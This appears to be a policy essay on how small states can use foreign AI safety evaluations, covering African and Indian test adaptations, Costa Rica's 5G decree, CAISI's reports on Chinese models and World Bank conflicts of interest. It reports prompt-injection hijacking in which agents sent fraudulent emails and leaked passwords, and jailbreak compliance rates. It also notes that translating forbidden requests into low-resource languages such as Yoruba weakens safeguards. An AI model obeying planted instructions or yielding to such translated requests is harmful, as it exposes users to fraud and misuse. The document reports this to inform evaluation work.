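Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, while Kenya's staff marked replies. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise that tested AI agents on tasks in eight languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computers, money and model access were never more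 than partly independent. Kenya's contribution makes the tests more valid for Kenya, but other countries still mostly decide which models the network tests and when.

### Which harms differ from place to place

To work out what changes between countries, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) divides a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). Its example is WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The hazard was the same everywhere, but health systems differed, and a strategy that worked in many regions failed in Africa.

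The places where AI systems are tested and used can differ in similar ways. Only about 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that WHO considers necessary for universal health coverage. Many safety plans rely on a person to notice the system's mistakes and step in. These plans work badly if the connection drops or the nearest nurse is busy with other patients.

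The amount of damage that counts as severe also differs between countries. Leading developers set thresholds for economic harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues point out that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of Britain's annual output but 150 percent of Kenya's. They propose a threshold of 5 percent of a country's GDP, which for Kenya would be about $6.5 billion. A developer using its own threshold could therefore ignore a disaster that would severely damage a small economy.

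They do not find a distinctively African form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. Models everywhere learn by the same kind of optimisation, on the same kinds of architecture. A model that has learned to exploit a loophole in its objective will do so in Lagos as in London. Unfamiliar languages and conditions may reveal an existing fault sooner. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) similarly call the risks from the most advanced models universal but unequal in their effects. They also propose test sets in more than 25 African languages.

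Ireri and colleagues limit their scheme to sudden, large-scale harm, so it leaves out much of what worries Orembo (2026), who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* lists credit scores that shut out informal workers, welfare decisions that cannot be appealed and medical translation that fails in a neglected language. Orembo also reports that a UN scientific panel noted cases in which machines translated antibiotics as insecticides. A health ministry is more likely to face these harms than a catastrophe. They come from using a system in a particular place, so no test of the model alone would find them all.

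Ireri and colleagues propose making local testing affordable by using a small, cheap model for most of the processing and an expensive one only for difficult cases. Testers can also compress large open models to run on ordinary hardware and use free tools such as Britain's Inspect. The costs may be lower than the proposal suggests. Ireri and colleagues say that a project using 50 million tokens, the word fragments companies charge for, could cost $6,000 a month, but at the price they quote, $10 per million, that many tokens cost $500.

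Small models tend to be worst at the languages in question, so the tier that uses them may miss the mistakes the test is meant to find. Native speakers would have to check a random sample of the cases that tier classifies as easy.

### What it took to adapt a test for India

Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted an American test of social bias. Each item describes a situation with something missing. Someone sees a grandfather and grandson walking slowly and drives them home, and the question is which of them was struggling to walk. The right answer is that one cannot tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The team's adaptation had four stages:

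1. They went through 200 American templates, keeping 164 as they were, changing 20 and dropping 16.
2. They collected 241 responses to an online form about stereotypes in India and kept those that at least three people had mentioned. They added others from published research and checked that each was really current, which left 307.
3. They wrote 139 new templates, each of which two reviewers had to approve.
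4. They used software to translate the questions into seven Indian languages and back into English, and had native speakers correct those whose meaning had drifted.

Of the American material, 82 percent needed no change, but none of it covered caste or region, so the templates on those subjects are all new. Even small changes could matter. For example, the team replaced an American supermarket with an Indian chain and changed which nationalities were linked to terrorism in the test.

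The new material in the Indian version of the test changed the results. On questions about disability, Meta's Llama model had a bias score of 0.11 on the American test and 0.33 on the Indian one, where zero means no lean towards the stereotype. Both versions were in English, so translation cannot explain the difference. Sarvam, an Indian model, had scores near zero on the American test when the answer was unclear, but showed bias on the Indian one. The team suspects that Sarvam's training data included the American questions.

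The test has limits. The models were small, the questions were all first written in English, and people who answer an online form shared partly on academic forums don't represent India as a whole. Still, the work depended far more on people who knew the country than on expensive computers. Others can now reuse the test, and *Inspect India Evals* (2026) has since included it in an open framework for testing models.

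### Severe risks and the case for borrowing

The case for relying on foreign tests is strongest for the most serious dangers. If a model can help someone design a pathogen or break into a bank's computers, it can do so wherever that person is. An attacker on another continent who writes in English can harm Kenya as easily as one in Mombasa. Tests for these dangers also require rare expertise and secret material, and export controls may restrict who can handle the questions, so a small state would be foolish to develop its own from scratch.

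*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) identifies two gaps in testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and advanced cyber risks. Testers work mainly in English, and a model's safeguards can weaken in other languages. The same answer can also do more harm in a country with few controls on biological materials. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, whose members would have to pay for much of the extra testing, so the admission deserves some weight.

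The first gap matters to rich countries as well. Anyone in London can use free software to translate a forbidden request into Yoruba, so people in any country can exploit a model's weakness in that language. The British institute therefore has its own reasons to pay for Yoruba tests, and a Nigerian regulator could offer the help of native speakers in return for the results.

### What to borrow and what to produce

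A state can rely on foreign findings about what a model is capable of, but evidence of a dangerous capability transfers better than evidence of safety. If British testers show that a model can write working malicious software, a regulator in Nairobi can treat that as true in Kenya. A finding that the model refuses to do so applies only to the languages and tricks the testers tried. The regulator can also rely on foreign evidence of deception or of a model exploiting loopholes, because the faults that cause these behaviors are in the model itself.

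Findings about accuracy, bias and the effects on people have to come from the country of use or somewhere very similar. Foreign work can still supply the method and many of the questions, as it did in India. The state must find out whether the system understands its languages, how it treats local groups, what happens when the power fails, and whether patients do better with it than without it.

Some of this checking is inexpensive. The health ministry could ask nurses to describe 60 emergencies in Hausa and count how many the chatbot misses. If the chatbot really catches 95 percent of such emergencies, it will miss eight or more in only about one in a hundred such tests. If it catches 75 percent, it will miss eight or more in about 99 in a hundred. Distinguishing a 95 percent catch rate from a 90 percent one equally reliably would take nearly 600 cases.

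## Assessments supplied by foreign governments

Sixty test calls in Hausa will not show whether criminals could use the chatbot's underlying model to break into hospital records. The ministry needs specialists to assess that, and many of them work for foreign governments. A foreign government may share its safety assessments to reduce risks that cross borders, since malicious software written in one country can shut down hospitals in another. It may also want to sell its companies' products, keep an ally, or make its own tests the international standard, which its companies will already meet.

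If an American institute finds that a Chinese chatbot obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in an email, publishing the finding protects the ministry relying on the assessment, helps American exporters and spreads American test methods. If the institute finds the same fault in an American chatbot, the shared risk is still a reason to publish, but publishing could hurt American exports. If both chatbots fail in Hausa, neither the American nor the Chinese government gains much by finding out.

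### Costa Rica and the 5G decree

These motives are hard to separate in one well-documented cybersecurity case. In spring 2022 Conti, a Russian ransomware gang, crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry, transport ministry and social security fund. The Record reports that the gang called for the overthrow of the government and demanded $20 million. Rodrigo Chaves, the newly elected president, declared a state of emergency. A second Russian gang, Hive, claimed another attack soon afterwards. According to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023), the Costa Rican government linked the attacks to its support for Ukraine.

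Chaves asked Washington for help, and in March 2023 the United States promised $25 million. The money was meant to pay for a national centre to detect and respond to attacks, and to protect government systems, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023). Congress still had to approve it (Lostri and Wood, *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response*, 2023). On 21 August Chaves and General Laura Richardson, the head of U.S. Southern Command, announced a further $9.8 million over three years, according to the command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023).

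Ten days later Costa Rica published a decree on 5G network security. It barred suppliers based in countries that had not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that aligns national laws on cybercrime and helps police forces cooperate. China had not joined, so Huawei could not bid. Chaves called this "the clearest standard", according to Nearshore Americas' *Following Washington Meeting, Costa Rica Excludes China from 5G Contracts*.

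A rule that judges equipment by whether the manufacturer's country has joined a cybercrime treaty is easy to apply, because an official can check the list of members in a minute without a laboratory or an engineer. But the treaty deals with criminal law, and joining it does not make a country's equipment any safer. The better argument for the rule is that testing equipment today cannot show what a government will order its manufacturer to do next year, though treaty membership is weak evidence of that too.

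Costa Rica's telecommunications regulator, SUTEL (2023), had objected to the rule before publication. It received the draft in confidence on 4 August and had ten days to comment. It replied that the draft covered only 5G, although older networks also carry risks and 5G antennas can run on a 4G core. It said the draft 5G tender already required operators to follow the industry's own security protocols. It also objected that the draft rule gave it duties on supply chains and cybersecurity that no law authorised. Costa Rica, a low-capacity state, thus had an official body able to criticise the rule but with no legal mandate to assess the equipment.

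Huawei brought a constitutional claim against ICE, the state electricity and telephone company, which was preparing to buy 5G equipment. The court rejected it in early 2024. Centroamérica360's *Sala de lo Constitucional de Costa Rica rechaza recurso de empresa china* quotes the judges as leaving the ordinary courts to decide whether the conditions lacked technical justification. Chaves and his technology minister read the ruling more broadly, as confirmation that the state could set such rules, according to Centroamérica360's *Fallo judicial respalda reglamento de ciberseguridad para el 5G en Costa Rica*.

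An administrative court then twice refused Huawei's request to suspend the decree. In Centroamérica360's *Empresa china Huawei sufre nueva derrota legal en batalla por 5G*, the minister says Huawei had not shown that the decree caused it real harm. Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, presents the decision as a finding that Huawei threatened national security in *Costa Rica rejects Huawei’s lawsuit, citing national security concerns* (2025). The court's refusals do not settle whether the equipment is safe, but a regulator in another country who read only that headline would think a court had assessed it.

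A union of ICE workers initially had more success. In February 2024 a judge provisionally suspended the decree at its request, RCR Wireless News (2024) reports. The court later dismissed that case too, finding no evidence of financial harm to ICE, according to Centroamérica360. ICE also had to abandon a $125 million tender. Convergencia Latina's *ICE declares 5G infrastructure bidding process null and void* (2025) attributes this to the legal disputes and adds that excluding Chinese suppliers had greatly raised the cost. That is plausible, but the increase can't be measured without a Chinese bid for comparison.

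In July 2026 Costa Rica's comptroller confirmed a $98 million 5G network award to the Swedish company Ericsson (Murillo, 2026, *Contraloría resuelve recursos de licitación 5G del ICE, mantiene adjudicación a Ericsson*). Samsung and Nokia had appealed on technical and financial grounds (Martínez, 2026, *Contraloría confirma adjudicación de red 5G del ICE a empresa Ericsson*). On 2 November, more than three years after the decree, the comptroller rejected an appeal over the network's data-transport lots (León, 2026, *Contraloría rechaza apelación contra adjudicación de partidas para red 5G del ICE*).

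### What caused the decree

The dates, sums and stated purposes of the aid are on record, but it is an inference that the United States asked for the decree or made its aid conditional on it. The main evidence is the timing, as the decree came ten days after the second aid announcement and two days after Chaves met President Biden in Washington. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Rodrigo Chaves Robles* (2023) also mentions American support for a semiconductor industry in the region, so cybersecurity money was not the only American support Chaves had to consider. In February 2025 Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, praised the exclusion of Huawei as a "model" for Latin America.

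The Washington meeting cannot have produced the idea, because SUTEL had the draft 25 days earlier, though the meeting may have affected the timing. The aid can also be explained without rivalry with China. The United States gave Albania $50 million after an attack linked to Iran, and Costa Rica had asked for help after a disaster. Washington wanted other Latin American governments to exclude Huawei too, but the University of Navarra's *5G auctions in Latin America do not veto Huawei* (2024) reports that only Costa Rica had banned Chinese equipment by May 2024. American pressure alone was evidently not enough. The difference in Costa Rica could have been the attacks, the aid, Chaves himself or all of them.

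Export interests do not explain American policy very well either, because the contract went to a Swedish company and the United States has no large maker of 5G radio equipment. Alliance and security interests explain it better. The European Union and European embassies publicly backed the decree in January 2024 (Fundación Andrés Bello, 2024), and Ericsson and Nokia are both European.

Huawei and China pressed their own interests. The Chinese embassy warned that the decree risked breaching the two countries' trade and investment agreements, according to Centroamérica360's *China presiona a Costa Rica para incluir a sus empresas*. Radio Free Asia repeats reports that at least 70 ICE officials attended banquets Huawei hosted and that 17 travelled to China on sponsored trips. According to La Nación's *Fiscalía acusa a cinco funcionarios y exfuncionarios del ICE*, prosecutors have accused five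 current and former ICE officials over an earlier Huawei contract and allege that the company irregularly handed over $6.7 million to reduce the price of its bid. Even unproven, these allegations are a reason not to treat ICE's earlier choice of Huawei as a neutral technical judgement.

American officials may never have needed to mention Huawei, because a government that relies on another for its cyber defences can work out what would please that government, much as Gujarat's auditors knew what the factories wanted. A ministry that accepts free AI testing from a foreign power would be similarly tempted to please that power when it next chose a vendor.

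### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, has a mandate that includes several of these motives. When the Commerce Department renamed the old safety institute in June 2025, it told CAISI to evaluate AI systems for security risks and to represent American interests abroad by guarding American technology against burdensome and unnecessary foreign regulation. If the health ministry required every vendor to hand over its test results, CAISI, whose reports the ministry reads, might well have to oppose the rule.

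NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government and as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. The government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in "adversaries'" systems. CAISI also tests American models, largely for comparison.

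In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

The security results matter more to a ministry. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace and planted malicious instructions where the agents would come across them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the leading American models. Some sent fraudulent emails or handed over passwords. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied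 with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said when announcing the results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to nearly every government outside the United States and China. The researchers were more careful than Lutnick, calling the findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The full report has a section on how CAISI judged the political narratives, although Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, complains that it doesn't explain this. A more serious criticism is that CAISI looked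 for only one government's propaganda. A Kenyan official might also want to know whether an American model repeats American official views, or how either model describes Kenya's maritime dispute with Somalia.

### What later evaluations add

CAISI has since published several more evaluations of Chinese models, and they are less one-sided than Lutnick's remark would lead one to expect.

| Chinese model and date of report | Unfavourable findings | Favourable findings |
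|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Behind leading American models, and heavily censored in Chinese | Most capable Chinese model at release, and fairly uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models, and never refused to build software exploits | Probably the most capable model with public weights, and no published hijacking attack worked on it |

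The favourable findings are more persuasive, because the politicians who oversee CAISI had no reason to want them. They also show how quickly a safety judgement goes out of date. If a ministry had rejected every Chinese model in 2025 because of the hijacking result, its evidence would not have held for GLM-5.2 nine months later.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 shows how a tester can make its unfavourable findings credible too. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which the Chinese model did badly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's list, which included tests that no outsider could have trained on, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. Comparing the two results offers a rare chance to measure what a vendor gains by choosing its own tests.

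CAISI combines the benchmarks using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the scores that best fit all the results, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. A single score is convenient, but it averages over hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics.

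For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It warns that the model may behave differently when used through the Chinese company's service, especially on security tests. A ministry that buys the service is therefore buying something CAISI did not test. Anyone who hosts the model can also remove its refusals, so CAISI regards the misuse results as a lower bound.

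A foreign laboratory with enough computing power could repeat the tests of Chinese models in these comparisons, because the weights are public. It could not fully repeat the tests of American models, because CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the leading models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Even a technically strong state therefore has to take the size of the gap between American and Chinese models partly on trust.

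Whether a finding is good or bad news also depends on who is reading it. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models that the testers did not name, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That is a poor result in a technology race, but it makes the model less worrying to a hospital that fears criminals will use AI to attack it.

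### Selling the systems and judging them

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to support packages of American AI for sale abroad, covering chips, models, security measures and applications, with government finance for the chosen companies. When a country buys such a package, the same department may have promoted the product, arranged help with the financing and published the test showing that the main alternative is dangerous. Each step could be sound, but under Thompson's definition the combination is a conflict of interest whether or not the testers are honest.

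China also combines assistance with influence. It presented an AI capacity-building plan for developing countries at the United Nations in 2024, and a year later proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that Ethiopia helped to found. *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Cai and Guan, 2026), argues that many states choose rules for AI while short of money, technology and skilled institutions. It recommends that regions recognise one another's testing tools and that aid agreements include clauses against lock-in. Both ideas would serve small states well. The report is less even-handed about suppliers, counting American safety standards among the means by which the United States shapes other countries' rules while describing China's programmes as an alternative form of cooperation.

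American politicians make the reverse argument. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that calls the free distribution of Chinese models a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence, and compares it with Huawei's spread through rural American networks. The report concedes that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance, and recommends building one. It also warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That may be true, but it would mean that no test result could clear a Chinese model, and the judgement would rest on the country of origin, as it did in Costa Rica.

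A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, and asks allies to act together against the spread of Chinese AI. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation. That is enough time to run a prepared set of automated tests, but not to find out how a model performs in a Nairobi clinic. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) opposes an outright ban but, as its title suggests, treats testing as a step towards restriction. A ministry reading such assessments should know what policy they are meant to support.

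### Britain and Singapore

Britain's interests are somewhat different. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, so the British government has less to gain from showing that a Chinese model is bad. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and its institute relies on agreements with developers for access to their most advanced models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly produced *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so a ministry should count it as one assessment, as WHO's rules on medicines would suggest.

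Inspect, Britain's free testing software, may be more useful to a small state than Britain's reports. CAISI uses it for some of its tests of Chinese models, and a university in Accra can run the same program with its own questions and compare the results. Singapore led the network's tests of one French and one American model in ten languages, so it had no product of its own in the comparison. It also has a practical interest in whether models work in Asian languages.

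### Using one rival against another

On some questions, the United States and China come close to the informants with opposing interests that Milgrom and Roberts describe. CAISI had good reason to expose DeepSeek's weakness against hijacking, which DeepSeek had little reason to advertise. The introduction to the Chinese translation on Huxiu notes that the United States restricted Russia's use of some American software and information services after the invasion of Ukraine. A ministry choosing an American chatbot should consider that the United States could restrict its access too, a risk that an American safety report is unlikely to mention.

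Small states can also use the rivalry between the United States and China to bargain. A government considering both an American and a Chinese system can ask each vendor to answer the other side's accusations in writing, and ask each government for the test logs behind its reports. Neighbouring countries could share what they obtain. For example, Kenya belongs to the testers' network with Britain and the United States, and Ethiopia belongs to the Chinese-led organisation, so each may receive material that the other does not.

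This only works if the state is free to choose. Both sides can react strongly to its choice. The United States praised one Costa Rican decision, while China responded to it with a warning about trade agreements. A government that depends on the United States for its cyber defences, or on China for its roads and loans, cannot credibly threaten to switch. Once a government has bought a system, the losing side also has less reason to keep testing it for that government.

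Even with opposed interests, the two powers leave some questions unassessed. When CAISI measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, it tested the model in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. The model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A Spanish-speaking ministry can take some comfort from the low Spanish score, but CAISI did not test Hausa or Amharic. Both powers also concentrate on the newest models, which a poor ministry may not be able to afford.

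The ministry could create a narrower rivalry between vendors by testing an American chatbot and a Chinese one on the same 60 emergency cases in Hausa, publishing both scores and announcing that it will repeat the test with new cases before signing a contract. The US and Chinese governments may not care how well a chatbot understands Hausa, but two companies competing for the contract would.

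## Development banks and foundations as lender, adviser and assessor

To pay whichever of the two companies wins, the ministry may borrow from a development bank, which is a lender owned by governments, or accept a grant from a foundation. Either funder can have conflicts of interest because it may do several jobs in the same project, even though it sells no chatbots and can look like the neutral party the ministry has lacked.

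Suppose a development bank lends the ministry $20 million for digital health, including the chatbot. The bank's advisers help the ministry write rules for medical AI, and its investment arm owns part of the company that hosts the service. When the project ends, bank staff report on whether it worked. A strict rule could delay the loan, and an order to close the service could reduce the value of the investment. A bad report would embarrass the colleagues who approved the project.

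Unlike a vendor, the bank has little money at stake in the chatbot. The government must repay the loan even if the chatbot fails, and governments in financial trouble usually keep paying development banks when they stop paying other lenders. But the bank's staff are under pressure to lend, because they get credit when the board approves a loan. Evidence about patients arrives years later, often after the staff have moved to another post. The bank does have a good reason to be honest, because it will probably still be working with the country in twenty years and will need its advice to be believed.

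### Who pays for each arm of the World Bank Group

The World Bank Group is five institutions under one president. Each is a separate legal body with its own finances.

| Arm | What it does | Where its money comes from | Its possible stake in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) | Lends to middle-income and creditworthy poorer governments | Bonds sold to investors and backed by member governments, and interest on loans | Lends the ministry the money |
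| International Development Association (IDA) | Gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest governments | Contributions from richer governments, repayments and bonds | Lends or grants the money |
| International Finance Corporation (IFC) | Lends to private companies and buys shares in them | Members' capital, bonds and investment returns | Finances the vendor or its data centre |
| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) | Insures foreign investors against political risks | Members' capital and investors' premiums | Insures the data centre |
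| International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) | Administers disputes between investors and states | The Bank's budget and fees from the parties | Handles the case if the owner sues |

The first two arms make up what people usually call the World Bank. In 2025 IFC agreed to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in several African countries, so it could realistically finance an AI supplier.

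MIGA's insurance can bring these interests into conflict. If it has insured the foreign owner of a data centre and the government seizes the building after a dispute over patients' records, MIGA may have to compensate the owner while its colleagues at the Bank are advising the same government on data protection. MIGA does not normally cover losses from ordinary, even-handed regulation, which limits the problem.

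Advice has its own funding. The Bank pays for some of it from its budget, donor governments and foundations pay for some through trust funds, and the governments receiving the advice can buy the rest directly.

The World Bank Group has a partial check on how it assesses its own projects. Bank staff rate each project when it closes, and the Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the board rather than management, then reviews the rating and sometimes lowers it. But the evaluators' budget still comes from the Bank, and they see most projects only after the money is spent.

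### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's best-known assessment failed because the Bank was also lender and adviser to the countries it assessed. *Doing Business*, an annual report that began in 2003, scored countries on how easy their laws made it to start and run a company, and later editions ranked 190 economies. Governments cared a great deal about it. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th within six years.

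The Bank also sold advice to governments that it ranked, under contracts called reimbursable advisory services. A government could therefore pay the Bank for help with business reforms whose results another team at the Bank would then score.

In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data internally. The Bank suspended the report two months later and hired WilmerHale, an American law firm, which published its findings on two editions in September 2021.

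The 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report was due to show China falling from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase with member governments, including China. According to the investigators, aides looked at several ways to improve the result, including adding Hong Kong's data to China's. Staff then changed answers about starting a business, borrowing and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th.

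The investigators said the pressure came from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected this account. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her as its head.

The other case was Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition. The changes moved its overall rank only from 63rd to 62nd, but they also let it replace Jordan as the most improved country. The investigators thought the likely aim was to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including its large advisory contracts.

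The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it published the investigation. A panel of outside academics had separately told it to stop scoring countries while charging them for advice on improving their scores. The replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and gives no overall ranking.

### What the case proves about a lender's assessments

The Saudi case fits the usual pattern of a customer getting a better rating by paying fees. In the Chinese case, according to the investigators, the main pressure came from the capital negotiations, which a ban on paid advice would not have affected. Any institution that depends on its member governments for money has some reason to please the larger ones when it assesses them.

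The changes were also hard for readers to detect. Many scores depended on how local lawyers interpreted the rules for an imaginary standard company, so staff could alter an answer and find a plausible reason for it. In Gujarat, engineers exposed false readings by measuring the pollution again, but these changes came to light only because insiders were willing to complain.

The Bank's own review found irregularities affecting four countries in the two editions, which does not show that most of the data were false. The true number of altered scores could be higher, because a review that starts from staff complaints will miss whatever nobody reported. The Bank also paid for the investigation and published conclusions that damaged its own leaders, so the case does not show that lenders are incapable of assessment.

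The rankings made the pressure worse because one altered answer could produce a headline. An AI project report contains no rankings, but it may similarly give a single verdict, such as "satisfactory". The ministry would learn more from the underlying figures and from how the verdict changed between the first and last drafts.

### What the Bank advises about AI

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that year's *World Development Report*, the Bank's main annual publication. Its advice on evaluation is demanding. It sets out four steps:

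1. Find out what the system is designed to achieve, and fix the minimum acceptable performance before testing it.
2. Test it on real data from the place of use, and do not deploy it if it fails.
3. Once it is running, track who uses it, whether they follow its recommendations and whether anyone manipulates it.
4. Compare the results and costs with the best available alternative, including the effects on people who do not use the system.

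An invented example in the report shows why the fourth step matters. A chatbot passes every accuracy test and correctly tells community health workers which pregnancies are dangerous, but it changes nothing because the women have no transport to a clinic. The health ministry could miss the same kind of problem if it counted correct referrals without checking how many callers reached a hospital.

Few governments are ready to follow this advice. In the Bank's survey, more than half of the lower-income governments had no way to evaluate the performance of their AI investments. The Bank therefore recommends that governments conduct impact evaluations with an outside partner and that donors prioritize funding them.

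According to the report, officials who write AI rules may also rely on the firms they regulate to explain what the technology can do. The number of firms lobbying the American government on AI nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. In Indonesia, investigators found that officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in return for kickbacks, costing the state 140.8 billion rupiah.

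The report recommends that governments avoid depending on one vendor when they buy. Contracts should give the government its records in a portable form and let it change models and reopen the competition. According to the World Bank, donors contribute to this dependence, because a low-cost pilot or donor-funded package can settle the choice of vendor before any tender. As the system accumulates conversation logs, settings and links to other software, leaving the vendor becomes more expensive every month.

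The report also criticizes governments for funding software as a project with a beginning and an end, so that the money runs out just when the system needs maintenance. Development loans cause the same problem because they normally have a closing date. The report recommends a permanent team and a stable budget, which the ministry would have to pay for from tax revenue after the loan is spent.

### Rules from an institution that lends

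The chapter on regulation advises countries to begin with the laws they already have. This suits a low-capacity state because existing laws can stop some harms without a testing laboratory. Senegal's data protection authority refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The Philippines used its cybercrime law to block xAI's chatbot Grok over its association with nonconsensual sexually explicit images. It lifted the block five days later, when xAI added safeguards.

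The chapter next recommends using voluntary industry standards as a starting point. These cost little to adopt, but companies have much of the expertise and time needed to write them, and only about a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. An institution that invests in technology companies has some interest in light rules, so a ministry might discount this advice. But the chapter also argues that market forces alone will not make AI trustworthy and that governments should turn critical standards into law where rights or safety are at stake, which weakens that suspicion.

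It also warns about trade agreements that stop governments from demanding source code or algorithms. Such a clause could prevent the health ministry from inspecting the chatbot even if its contract allowed inspection. The World Bank recommends an exception for regulators and for government purchases.

The chapter says development banks have a critical role in spreading norms for AI through their lending and policy advice. It treats this as an advantage and does not discuss what happens when a bank has money in the systems that those norms would restrict.

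The people consulted also had interests. Google's global head of public policy sat on the report's advisory panel, along with ministers or senior officials from India, Morocco, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. A Saudi government business centre hosted one of the consultations. Nothing suggests that any of them changed a finding, and the panel also included people who examine AI systems critically. But if the Bank had published the panel's comments and its own replies, readers could have checked for themselves.

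The best evidence of the report's independence is that it includes unwelcome material. In Bangladesh, researchers compared two ways of finding the poorest 21 percent of households for cash payments. A conventional survey of possessions found 52 percent of them. Machine learning on mobile phone records found 32 percent, not far above the 21 percent expected from random selection. The Bank uses the result to warn against the phone-record method.

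### The health studies

The foreword is much more optimistic than the evidence on health supports. It suggests that AI could extend services to billions of people, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The researchers Sautmann and Weinert searched the medical literature for the report with help from OpenAI's GPT-5, screening more than 280,000 papers and finding 9,762 about health interventions that use AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured the tool's causal effects.

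A World Bank heading says only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its impact on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. This misreads the Bank's own numbers. The researchers had already excluded studies from well-equipped hospitals and studies of tools for specialists, so a large German trial that counted deaths would not be among the 17 studies counted. The figure shows how little evidence exists for clinics in poor places. Of the 57 studies relevant to such clinics, 30 percent measured effects.

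The 17 include studies that measured the quality, quantity or cost of care, so fewer than 17 may have measured whether patients got better.

### What the Bank finances

The report's advice accompanies a growing programme of loans and services. Paul's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* describes the strategy that the Bank announced in Seoul on 20 October 2026. The strategy combines the group's public and private money to extend internet access, digital skills and practical uses of AI. One part will offer countries shared computing power for AI on a pay-as-you-go basis, first in Africa and Latin America.

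Shared computing could fit the Bank's own advice well. A ministry that rents capacity by the hour does not have to build a data centre, and it may be able to switch when a better offer appears, depending on how the service is set up. If the service runs on one company's machines and software, several countries will depend on the same supplier. The Bank would then have a reason to want the capacity used, as it would with any underused project it had financed.

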